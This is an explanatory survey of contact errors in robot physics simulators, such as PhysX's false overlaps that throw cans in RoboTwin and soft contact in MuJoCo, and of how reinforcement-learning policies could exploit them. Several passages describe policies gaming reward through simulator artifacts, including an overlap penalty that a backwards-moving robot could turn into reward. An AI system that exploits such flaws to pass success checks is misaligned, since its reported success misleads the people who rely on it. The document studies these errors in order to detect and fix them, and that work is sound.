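Zhou and colleagues ran a stress test to study how engines remove overlaps, separately from how PhysX came to report a false one. They placed the can in the basket at 300 positions, without a robot, and released it. Most positions had a real overlap of at least 5 mm. They counted the can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

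| Engine and setting | Thrown (%) | Exit speed (m/s) | Distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91 | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can of 100 g instead of 10 g | 90 | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver passes | 90 | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 1 m/s | 65 | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation capped at 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
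| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42 | 1.99 | 3.8 |

The can's mass makes little difference to how often PhysX throws it, as the formula b·d/h would suggest, since it does not include mass. More solver passes nearly double the exit speed. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's suggestion to add velocity passes to reduce the energy that the correction adds. But position passes also rose in the test, from 10 to 32, so the result does not isolate the effect of velocity passes.

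In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues pushed the can 20 mm straight down into the basket floor. The can left at 4.20 m/s in PhysX, 1.05 m/s in MuJoCo and 1.02 m/s in Bullet. When they raised Bullet's correction fraction, the b in the formula, to 0.8, the can left at 10.22 m/s. Any of these engines can therefore throw objects if its settings remove deep overlaps quickly enough. The can left more slowly in MuJoCo and Bullet largely because their default settings remove overlaps more gradually.

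PhysX's response also depends on depth in a way the formula does not predict. In the main stress test, the median exit speed was 0.13 m/s for overlaps below 10 mm and 9.4 m/s for deeper ones. The formula would give 2.5 m/s at 10 mm. Zhou and colleagues do not explain the jump, but it may be why an ordinary grasp, which produces only shallow overlaps, does not throw the can.

### Replacing the constant

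To repair the engine, Zhou and colleagues changed only the threshold in a copy of SAPIEN's library. In 60 scenes per task, scripted demonstrations with an ejection fell from 18 to 1 for the can and from 6 to 0 for a stack of three bowls. They then reran two policies on the five container tasks, with 20 new attempts at each. The second policy, HyVLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

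| Policy | Successes, released engine | Successes, repaired engine | Attempts with an ejection, released | Attempts with an ejection, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 12 | 0 |
| HyVLA | 90 of 100 | 94 of 100 | 10 | 1 |

The repair clearly reduced ejections, but the gain in success is less certain because there were so few attempts. LingBot-VA attempted 83 scenes in both engines. Eight scenes succeeded only in the repaired engine and two only in the released one, and a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in nine. HyVLA's larger follow-up gives stronger evidence of a gain, since it succeeded in 196 of 200 attempts after the repair, up from 179 before. LingBot-VA's score on 39 other tasks barely changed, from 721 to 719 of 780, so the repair does not seem to make the benchmark easier in general.

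The repair also changed the ranking of five models. The released engine ranked HyVLA first, although it came fourth on a real robot, while the repaired engine ranked the models in the same order as the robot. This agreement is fragile because the margins are small. HyVLA finished behind LingBot-VLA by 94 to 95 in the repaired engine and by 20 to 21 out of 30 on the robot. Including HyVLA's 200 further attempts raises its success rate to 96.7%, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA in simulation.

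Capping the separation speed throughout an episode is easier than replacing the constant, but it has side effects. With a cap of 1 m/s, LingBot-VA improved from 67 to 81 successes in 90 attempts at the can task. In Place Object Basket, which already had few ejections, LingBot-VA's success rate fell from 90% to 50%, and HyVLA's fell from 19 of 20 to 10 of 22.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that a permanent cap changes the task, but they do not identify which movement it disrupts. With the cap at 1 m/s, PhysX can still remove 4 mm of overlap per step, so the cap should affect only deeper overlaps. When they applied the cap to one object for just 0.3 seconds in 133 episodes without an ejection, no outcome changed.

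SAPIEN 3.0.3 still contains PhysX 5.3.1. Users who update only the simulator may therefore keep a fault that PhysX's developers removed in version 5.4.0.

### Ejections that ended in success

A policy can still succeed after an ejection, because the can may land back in the basket. On the five container tasks, 19 of LingBot-VA's successes included an ejection. Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the cap applied only to the ejected object, from 0.1 seconds before the ejection to 0.2 seconds after it, and 10 of the 19 failed. Three of HyVLA's four successes with an ejection also failed on replay.

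These replays suggest that the fault sometimes causes successes as well as failures. The cap itself probably did not cause the new failures, since it changed none of the 133 episodes without an ejection. But a replay repeats the recorded commands even after the can has taken a different path. If the can flew out in the original episode and the robot put it back, the robot would repeat those recovery movements in the replay while the can was still in the basket, and might knock it out. Some of the 10 original successes could therefore reflect a good recovery instead of a lucky ejection.

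Under the same cap, 21 of LingBot-VA's 40 failures with an ejection became successes, and 10 successes became failures. Its success rate on the five tasks rose from 83.1% to 87.3%, so the released benchmark had understated its performance.

### What reward training could reinforce

Zhou and colleagues studied only evaluation, so any effect on a policy trained in this engine is an inference. Researchers do use RoboTwin for reinforcement learning. In *RLinf-VLA* (2025), Zang, Wei and colleagues trained a separate model for each of six tasks and averaged a success rate of 84.63%. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* (2026) describes training on seven tasks, including placement and stacking, with a reward of 1 if the simulator's success check passes and 0 otherwise. In *eRLT* (2026), the policy loses one point per step until it succeeds. Neither reward distinguishes a can that the robot placed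 from one that flew up and fell back in.

LingBot-VA succeeded in 51 of 53 can attempts without an ejection (96%) but in only 16 of 37 with one (43%). A policy trained on such outcomes would probably learn to avoid placements that trigger the false contact. It might, for example, keep the can away from a part of the wall that would be harmless in a real basket. The policy would then be adapting to the engine's error but not exploiting it, because the error lowers the reward.

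Training could discourage correct placements. *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?* uses GRPO with groups of eight attempts. Standard GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose all eight attempts place the can correctly, but PhysX throws one can out of the basket. The average reward is 7/8, so that attempt scores 7/8 below average and each of the others scores 1/8 above it. The policy update would discourage that correct placement seven times as strongly as it encouraged any of the others.

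A weak policy has more to gain from an ejection. If it normally places the can correctly in only 20% of attempts, and an ejected can still lands in the basket 43% of the time, triggering ejections would more than double its success rate. The 43% figure is doubtful for a weak policy, however, because it comes from a policy that usually places the can well, and cans ejected from worse positions may return less often.

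A policy might find ejections hard to control, even if they earned reward. A rejected triangle can miss the threshold by a fraction of a percent, and the false contact in the 22 m/s episode depended on information that PhysX had stored five steps earlier. In another test, LingBot-VA took over from replays of 21 failed can attempts, one second before each ejection. It succeeded in 10 of them with the physics unchanged, because slightly different actions often avoided the ejection. A policy that varied its movements in training would therefore see many more examples of avoiding the fault than of using it to throw the can reliably into the basket.

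The incentive also depends on the task. *eRLT* uses three RoboTwin tasks: adjusting a bottle, moving a can to a pot and placing a container on a plate. Zhou and colleagues found no ejections in 40 LingBot-VA episodes of each task, so agents trained on them probably had little chance to exploit the fault or learn to avoid it.

### Other benchmarks and uncertain detections

SimuGuard's flags are reliable for the can task but much less reliable elsewhere. Five robotics engineers watched 40 clips of flagged can episodes without knowing where they came from, and judged the motion in 37 to be physically implausible. Only about 26% of flagged episodes on RoboLab contained a real fault, as did about 30% on RoboDojo, another benchmark that runs on PhysX. One of the researchers, working alone, judged the clips from these two benchmarks. Many of the false alarms on RoboLab came from a shelf rack sliding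 on a table or from a fruit that started out overlapping its plate.

Some of the real faults in RoboDojo have a different cause from those in RoboTwin. In one task, where the robot puts tubes into a rack, PhysX reported an overlap of about 13 mm between a tube and the rack, and the tube flew off at 2.6 m/s. When Zhou and colleagues ran the same moment with PhysX on the CPU instead of the GPU, the overlap disappeared. The triangle threshold plays no part in the GPU version, and they have not found the faulty step in its code.

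RoboLab also has ejections that begin with real overlaps. In one, a spoon moved 17 mm into a plate within a single step, and PhysX pushed the two apart. A better distance calculation would not prevent this, because the overlap was real.

MuJoCo can also produce false contacts, though the audit found few ejections in it. In one attempt at LIBERO, a set of household tasks, MuJoCo calculated that a mug and a plate in a microwave overlapped by 242.8 mm and pushed them apart with a force of 412 N. A separate distance calculation in MuJoCo gave 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s, and the attempt failed. This was one of two ejections in 400 LIBERO attempts.

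In 650 of 2,000 stored starting scenes from LIBERO, objects start inside the floor or table. MuJoCo pushes a bottle of salad dressing out of the floor at 1.38 m/s from a depth of 37.7 mm, a carton of milk at 1.27 m/s from 34.8 mm, and a tin of soup at 0.86 m/s from 23.6 mm. These speeds are proportional to the depth δ, as the formula δ/(e·τ) predicts for a critically damped contact, and they fit a time constant τ of about 10 milliseconds.

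The bottle hops almost 10 cm into the air, but a policy cannot exploit this because the objects land within 0.3 seconds and LIBERO lets them settle for 0.75 seconds before the policy first acts. π0.5, the policy in this test, succeeded in 96.2% of the attempts that started with embedded objects and in 94.8% of the others.

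## Whether more exact contact models would stop the exploits

PhysX threw cans because of an unintended error in its distance test, but many other artifacts come from approximations that engine designers chose, such as MuJoCo's soft contacts and the friction pyramid. Specialists disagree about whether engines should drop these approximations. The choice affects training because a policy can exploit only the contact errors its engine makes.

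### The case for exact laws

In *Dojo* (2022), Howell, Le Cleac'h and colleagues argue that widely used physics engines hold robotics back through flaws such as bodies sinking into each other and objects creeping when they should be at rest. They also object that many engines put the appearance of realism ahead of accuracy. Their engine, Dojo, solves the full nonlinear contact problem, with hard contact, a round friction cone and maximum dissipation.

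Dojo reaches the exact laws through a series of easier problems. It replaces the Signorini condition φ·N = 0 with

φ·N = κ,

where κ is a small positive number. Bodies then repel each other slightly before they touch, and the force rises smoothly as the gap closes. The solver lowers κ until the repulsion at a distance has almost vanished.

Other methods aim to guarantee that bodies never overlap. Le Lidec and colleagues cite one, Ferguson and colleagues' *Intersection-free Rigid Body Dynamics* (2021), among recent attempts to make simulators more accurate and robust. These methods typically add a repulsive force that grows without limit as the gap between bodies closes. They also check each body's whole path during a time step instead of only its position at the end, so a fast ramp or peg cannot jump through a wall between two checks. But they require more computation, and bodies push on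 each other across a small gap.

### The case for soft contact

MuJoCo's designers chose a convex problem because it has a unique solution that a solver can find reliably. Acosta and colleagues say this choice gave the engine the speed that made it popular for reinforcement learning. The exact contact laws do not guarantee such a solution, and Howell and colleagues acknowledge that Dojo could fail to converge, although they have not found this to be a problem in practice. Le Lidec and colleagues, who criticise MuJoCo's softness, accept that samples of limited but controlled accuracy are still useful for training, whereas a failed simulation is wasted.

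Drake's developers have a physical reason for softness, which is that real objects deform. In the version that Acosta and colleagues tested, the normal force on a body at depth d is

N = k·d·(1 + b·w),

where w is the speed at which the overlap deepens, k is the stiffness and b sets how much energy the contact absorbs. The force depends on depth and speed but not on the body's mass, so users can enter the stiffness of a real rubber pad directly. MuJoCo's usual settings do not allow this.

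*Complementarity-Free Multi-Contact Modeling and Optimization for Dexterous Manipulation* (Jin, 2024) drops the exact contact conditions. To plan its movements, a robot hand must predict the effects of many possible finger motions, and abrupt switches between sticking, sliding and separating slow that search. Jin's model predicts where the bodies would go without contact, then pushes them back in proportion to how much that motion would violate the contact constraints. A single formula gives the next position, so the controller can update its plan 50 to 100 times per second. The controller succeeded in 96.5% of attempts on average across several hand tasks. Jin offers the model as a planning aid and does not claim that it can compete with accurate simulators.

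Soft contact can also make learning easier. When a finger hovers just above a block, a hard-contact engine computes zero force, even if the finger moves slightly. The gradient, which measures how the outcome changes with the action, is therefore zero and doesn't show that pressing down would help. Howell and colleagues accept this point, so Dojo moves bodies under nearly hard contact but computes gradients from intermediate solutions in which κ is still well above zero. With these gradients, simple policies for HalfCheetah and a four-legged robot called Ant needed 5 to 10 times fewer samples to reach similar rewards.

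This advantage applies mainly to methods that use gradients or plan inside the engine. Proximal Policy Optimization, which trained OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, learns from rewards alone, without the engine's gradients.

### A sliding cube under four contact models

In 2023, Le Lidec and colleagues compared the contact formulations separately from the engines that use them. They rewrote the contact solvers in one program, ContactBench, with shared code for collision detection and the motion of jointed bodies, so any difference in the results had to come from the contact model or its solver. In the simplest test, a cube slides across a flat floor, and theory gives its exact path and energy loss.

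| Formulation | Engines that use it | What the cube did |
|---|---|---|
| LCP with a friction pyramid | Bullet, PhysX | Drifted sideways off its straight path |
| Convex relaxation | MuJoCo, Drake | Bounced, and its energy departed from the exact value |
| RaiSim's model | RaiSim | Lost less energy than it should have |
| Full nonlinear problem | Dojo | Closely matched the theory |

In another test, Le Lidec and colleagues dragged a 1 kg cube with a force that grew from 0 to 20 N in one second. Under the convex relaxation, the error in the cube's path was proportional to the time step h. With a friction coefficient μ of 0.4, the cube's speed |v| reaches about 6.5 m/s at the end of the second, so the gliding gap h·μ·|v| reaches 2.6 mm at a time step of 1 millisecond. They note that such speeds are high for robotics.

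A solver can violate the laws of contact even when its formulation includes them all. Le Lidec and colleagues stacked a 1,000 kg cube on a 1 g cube, and every solver that treats one contact at a time failed, including PGS applied to the full nonlinear problem. This mass ratio is extreme, but the errors shrink only as the masses become more equal, and robot tasks often involve light objects, such as the 10 g can in RoboTwin. The test may also understate PGS's errors in practice, because Le Lidec and colleagues generally allowed up to 10,000 passes per step, while the peg simulation in *Factory* used four passes to correct positions.

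They also ran one controller for a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, under the different models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the choice of model hardly affected the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the speeds under the convex relaxation and RaiSim's model differed clearly from the speed under the full problem. Contact errors therefore matter most when feet slip, which is also when a policy could gain most from them. The test used no real robot. Its reference was the full problem solved with PGS, which sometimes failed to converge on the bumpy ground.

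### Dojo's drop test

Howell and colleagues compared Dojo with MuJoCo by dropping a simulated Atlas humanoid onto a flat floor. MuJoCo failed at a time step of 100 milliseconds. At 10 milliseconds the feet sank 28 mm into the floor, and at 1 millisecond they sank 46 mm. In Dojo the feet stayed less than a hundred-thousandth of a millimetre above the floor at all three time steps.

The penetration depths in MuJoCo are large enough to matter, but they may reflect its default settings, since the paper gives no contact settings for this test. MuJoCo scales contact stiffness to the inertia it estimates at the contact. That estimate is small for a foot on a leg that can bend, even though the foot has to stop the whole robot. If the time constant was the default 20 milliseconds, cutting it to 5 would make the feet sink about a quarter as far on impact and a sixteenth as far under a steady load.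 Howell and colleagues object that stiffer settings make MuJoCo's contact problem increasingly difficult. Testing a range of time constants would have shown how much of the 46 mm users can remove before the problem becomes too difficult to solve.

The friction test shows the cause of its error more clearly. A box slid across a floor in Dojo and MuJoCo, first with a four-sided friction cone and then with a round one. With the four-sided cone, the box drifted sideways in both engines. With the round cone, it moved straight in Dojo and turned slightly in MuJoCo. Only the cone changed between the two Dojo runs, so the four-sided cone must have caused the drift there.

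Accuracy made Dojo slower and limited what it could simulate. It simulated the Atlas robot in real time, at 65 steps per second, so a year of simulated practice would take a year on one computer. Howell and colleagues expected better code to speed it up. The 2022 version could compute contacts only between flat surfaces and points, spheres or capsules, so it could not simulate a peg in a hole or a can in a basket. Howell and colleagues had not tested whether policies trained in Dojo work on real robots.

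### Recorded impacts of a cube and a robot

The contact laws are themselves idealisations, so comparing engines with theory cannot settle whether hard contact is more realistic. In 2021 Acosta and colleagues compared three engines with recordings of 550 real tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They tuned each engine's friction, stiffness and damping to match the tosses as closely as possible. The results table shows the average errors that remained.

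| Engine and contact model | Position error (% of cube width) | Rotation error (degrees) | Best-fitting friction coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake, compliant | 13.5 | 16.5 | 0.10 |
| Bullet, rigid | 14.9 | 16.5 | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo, convex relaxation | 25.1 | 21.7 | 0.22 |

Acosta and colleagues found that the compliant model and the rigid one did about equally well. MuJoCo did worse because its impacts lasted longer, with lower peak forces, deeper overlap and more bounce. No setting they tried removed this error across all the tosses.

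An engine can fit the data well on average and still get a force wrong. At the measured friction coefficient of 0.18, a sideways push of 0.65 N should start the 0.37 kg cube sliding, but with Drake's best-fitting coefficient, 0.36 N is enough. Acosta and colleagues suggest that each engine needs its own coefficient to make up for effects that its model omits. Bullet's best-fitting coefficient of 0.36 may have a simpler explanation. Bullet multiplies the coefficients of the two surfaces, so if 0.36 applied only to the cube and the table kept Bullet's default of 0.5, the product would be exactly 0.18.

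The second set of recordings came from 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. Acosta and colleagues compared Drake and MuJoCo over the 50 milliseconds around each landing, using a weighted sum of errors in position and speed. The total error was 30.0 for MuJoCo and 38.0 for Drake. The two engines used different models of Cassie's leg linkages, so the gap may have little to do with contact. Both reproduced the vertical motion of the pelvis well.

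The best contact settings for Cassie were much softer than those for the cube. Acosta and colleagues attribute this to the rubber pads on its feet and the robot's overall flexibility, which spread an impact over tens of milliseconds. A perfectly hard floor contact would have been less realistic. But a window this short gives little information about how far the feet sink into the floor at rest. Even low stiffness values worked in MuJoCo, probably because damping supplies most of the force during a fast impact.

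An engine's average accuracy on ordinary motions is also a poor predictor of how easily agents can exploit it, because training searches for motions that earn unusually high rewards. All three engines failed on some of the tosses, often when an edge or corner of the cube struck the table while sliding. Sims's jumping creatures also relied on a collision between corners. To judge how exploitable an engine is, researchers would need to measure its largest errors across the motions a policy can produce.

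Howell and colleagues used recordings from the same cube-toss project to estimate the cube's shape and friction with Dojo. They fitted predictions of single time steps and did not report whole-toss errors comparable with those above, so their results do not show whether Dojo would have predicted the tosses more accurately than Drake and Bullet.

Newer solvers have not ended the disagreement. Beker and colleagues (2026) place the newer simulators Simple and Kamino in the same broad family as MuJoCo, Bullet and Drake, and still warn that convex relaxations can cause lift-off and creep. They also mention recent convex versions of compliant contact and integrators that control their own error. By contrast, MuJoCo's September 2026 integrator by default softens contact springs that are too stiff for the time step.

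### Learning to climb by walking through obstacles

Overlap does not always damage learning. In *Robot Parkour Learning* (Zhuang, Fu and colleagues, 2023), small four-legged robots that practised by passing through obstacles did well when the obstacles became solid. The robots had to climb onto boxes, leap over gaps, crawl under bars and tilt sideways to squeeze through slits. A robot that meets a solid box early in training gets stuck in front of it and seldom discovers that climbing would earn more reward.

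They therefore trained each of these skills in two stages:

1. The obstacles are penetrable. The robot earns reward for moving forward at about 1 m/s with little energy, and pays a penalty for overlap. As a robot learns to overlap less, its obstacles become harder.
2. The obstacles are solid, and the overlap penalty no longer applies. Training continues from the policy learned in the first stage.

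To measure overlap, Zhuang and colleagues placed test points throughout the robot's body, with more around the motors in its hips and shoulders. The penalty at each step is

(α·n + β·D)·v,

where n is the number of points inside an obstacle, D is the sum of their depths, v is the robot's forward speed, and α and β are constants. They included the speed to stop the robot from sprinting through obstacles. Suppose an overlap costs c per second and the obstacle has length L. Without the speed factor, crossing it costs c·L/v, so doubling the speed halves the penalty. With the factor, the cost is c·L at any speed.

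The formula leaves a smaller loophole because v is negative when a robot moves backwards, which turns the penalty into a reward. A robot could gain reward by entering an obstacle with few points overlapping and backing out with many, although it would lose reward for moving the wrong way. *Humanoid Parkour Learning* (2024) uses a similar penalty but closes this loophole by multiplying each point's depth by its speed in any direction.

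The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over 100 trials and three random seeds, for policies that received exact measurements of the obstacles. The test obstacles were harder than those in training.

| Skill | Solid obstacles only | Penetrable, then solid |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 0 | 95 |
| Leap | 0 | 82 |
| Crawl | 93 | 100 |
| Tilt | 86 | 100 |

Policies trained with the penetrable stage learned the two hardest skills, climbing and leaping, while those trained only with solid obstacles failed. A standard method that rewards exploration also failed to learn either skill with solid obstacles. The comparison may overstate the effect of overlap itself. The rule that adjusts difficulty depends on the overlap penalty, so the policies trained only with solid obstacles presumably lacked that rule too.

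Zhuang and colleagues then trained a single policy in Isaac Gym to imitate the specialists using only a depth camera and the robot's own sensors. On a real robot, it climbed 40 cm obstacles and leapt 60 cm gaps in 80% of attempts, with 10 attempts per test. Two years earlier, Acosta and colleagues had left Isaac Gym out of their comparison because users could not adjust its contact compliance, and without that adjustment it simulated the cube tosses poorly. A policy can therefore work on a real robot even if its simulator is inaccurate for one kind of impact.

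Despite this success, overlap can still do harm. Zhuang and colleagues introduced the overlap deliberately, measured it, penalized the robot for it and then removed it. A policy that sinks a robot's fingers into a block because the engine is soft usually receives no penalty, and it keeps the advantage throughout training. Zhuang and colleagues' result is closer to Monaci and colleagues' finding that a small navigation network learned more when it first trained with sliding along walls allowed.

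### Errors that exact force laws leave in place

More exact contact models would remove the errors that some exploits depend on. The gripper that snapped around a can probably could not have done so if the engine had kept the fingertips on the can's surface. A round friction cone would remove any advantage from grip that varies with direction.

Exact force laws can worsen the effects of wrong collision geometry. In the false contact, PhysX reported a 27.5 mm overlap between pieces that were not touching. A solver that enforces φ ≥ 0 exactly has to remove all of that overlap within one RoboTwin time step, which is fast enough to throw a can 2.4 m into the air. With the same false overlap, a MuJoCo contact with default settings would push the can away at about 0.5 m/s, and the can would rise just over 1 cm. Soft contact limits the effect of the error because it corrects a sudden overlap gradually.

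Intersection-free methods avoid ejections of this kind only if the bodies start apart and the engine has the right shapes. Many of LIBERO's starting scenes contain overlaps, as do the public models of an RJ45 plug and socket. A method that guarantees no new overlap cannot start from such a scene until someone removes the existing overlaps.

Exact contact laws also don't correct wrong friction values. Dojo would faithfully reproduce the mismatched friction of Walker2d's feet. A better solver would not affect Habitat's sliding rule or box surfing either.

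The physical model of an object can be wrong in other ways. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) describes training a simulated robot arm to operate objects with moving parts, where policies sometimes succeeded by exploiting simulator artifacts even though the objects moved implausibly. In a task that involved moving a bag's handle, policies succeeded every time with one method of refining the object model and never with the other three. The paper concludes that a high success rate shows that a policy can learn in a simulator, not that the physics is right.

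Some shortcuts are unreliable on real robots even when the simulated physics is correct. The robots in *Humanoid Parkour Learning* tended to use the edges of obstacles when leaping, which works in simulation but leaves no room for motor errors on a real robot. An exact contact model would still have allowed this. To discourage it, the researchers placed invisible obstacles in the terrain and penalised any overlap with them.

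A simulator can solve the contact laws perfectly and still model the wrong material. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph on AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that an unsuitable rigid-body approximation can produce systematic errors. It recommends validating any type of model under the conditions of the task. Such validation may favour a hard contact model for a steel peg, but it favours a softer model for Cassie's rubber feet.

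### Training the same policy under several contact models

A direct test would be to train the same policy under several contact models and count the exploits under each. None of the comparisons above does this, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Le Lidec and colleagues ran one controller under several models but did not train it. Howell and colleagues trained HalfCheetah in Dojo but did not train a matching policy in MuJoCo, and they reported rewards but no count of unphysical behaviour. The comparison of HalfCheetah's gaits in Brax and MuJoCo comes closer, but it did not isolate the contact model.

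Researchers have searched engines for faults in other ways. Zhou and colleagues' PhyFu (2023) generates tests for physics engines and checks for results that break physical laws. Their PhysiXFails (2025) finds such faults in games and other software built on the engines. Neither tool tests robot policies. Reinforcement learning also searches for unusual results, but it is guided towards those that earn a higher reward.

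ContactBench would suit the missing experiment because its contact models share the same collision detection. Researchers could train a walker or a gripper under each model with the same reward and several random seeds. Before and after training, they could measure deep overlaps, friction forces above Coulomb's limit and energy that neither the motors nor gravity supplied. Each policy would need the same number of attempts. With equal computing time instead, a slower exact solver would allow fewer attempts, and its policies might show fewer exploits because they had fewer chances to find them.
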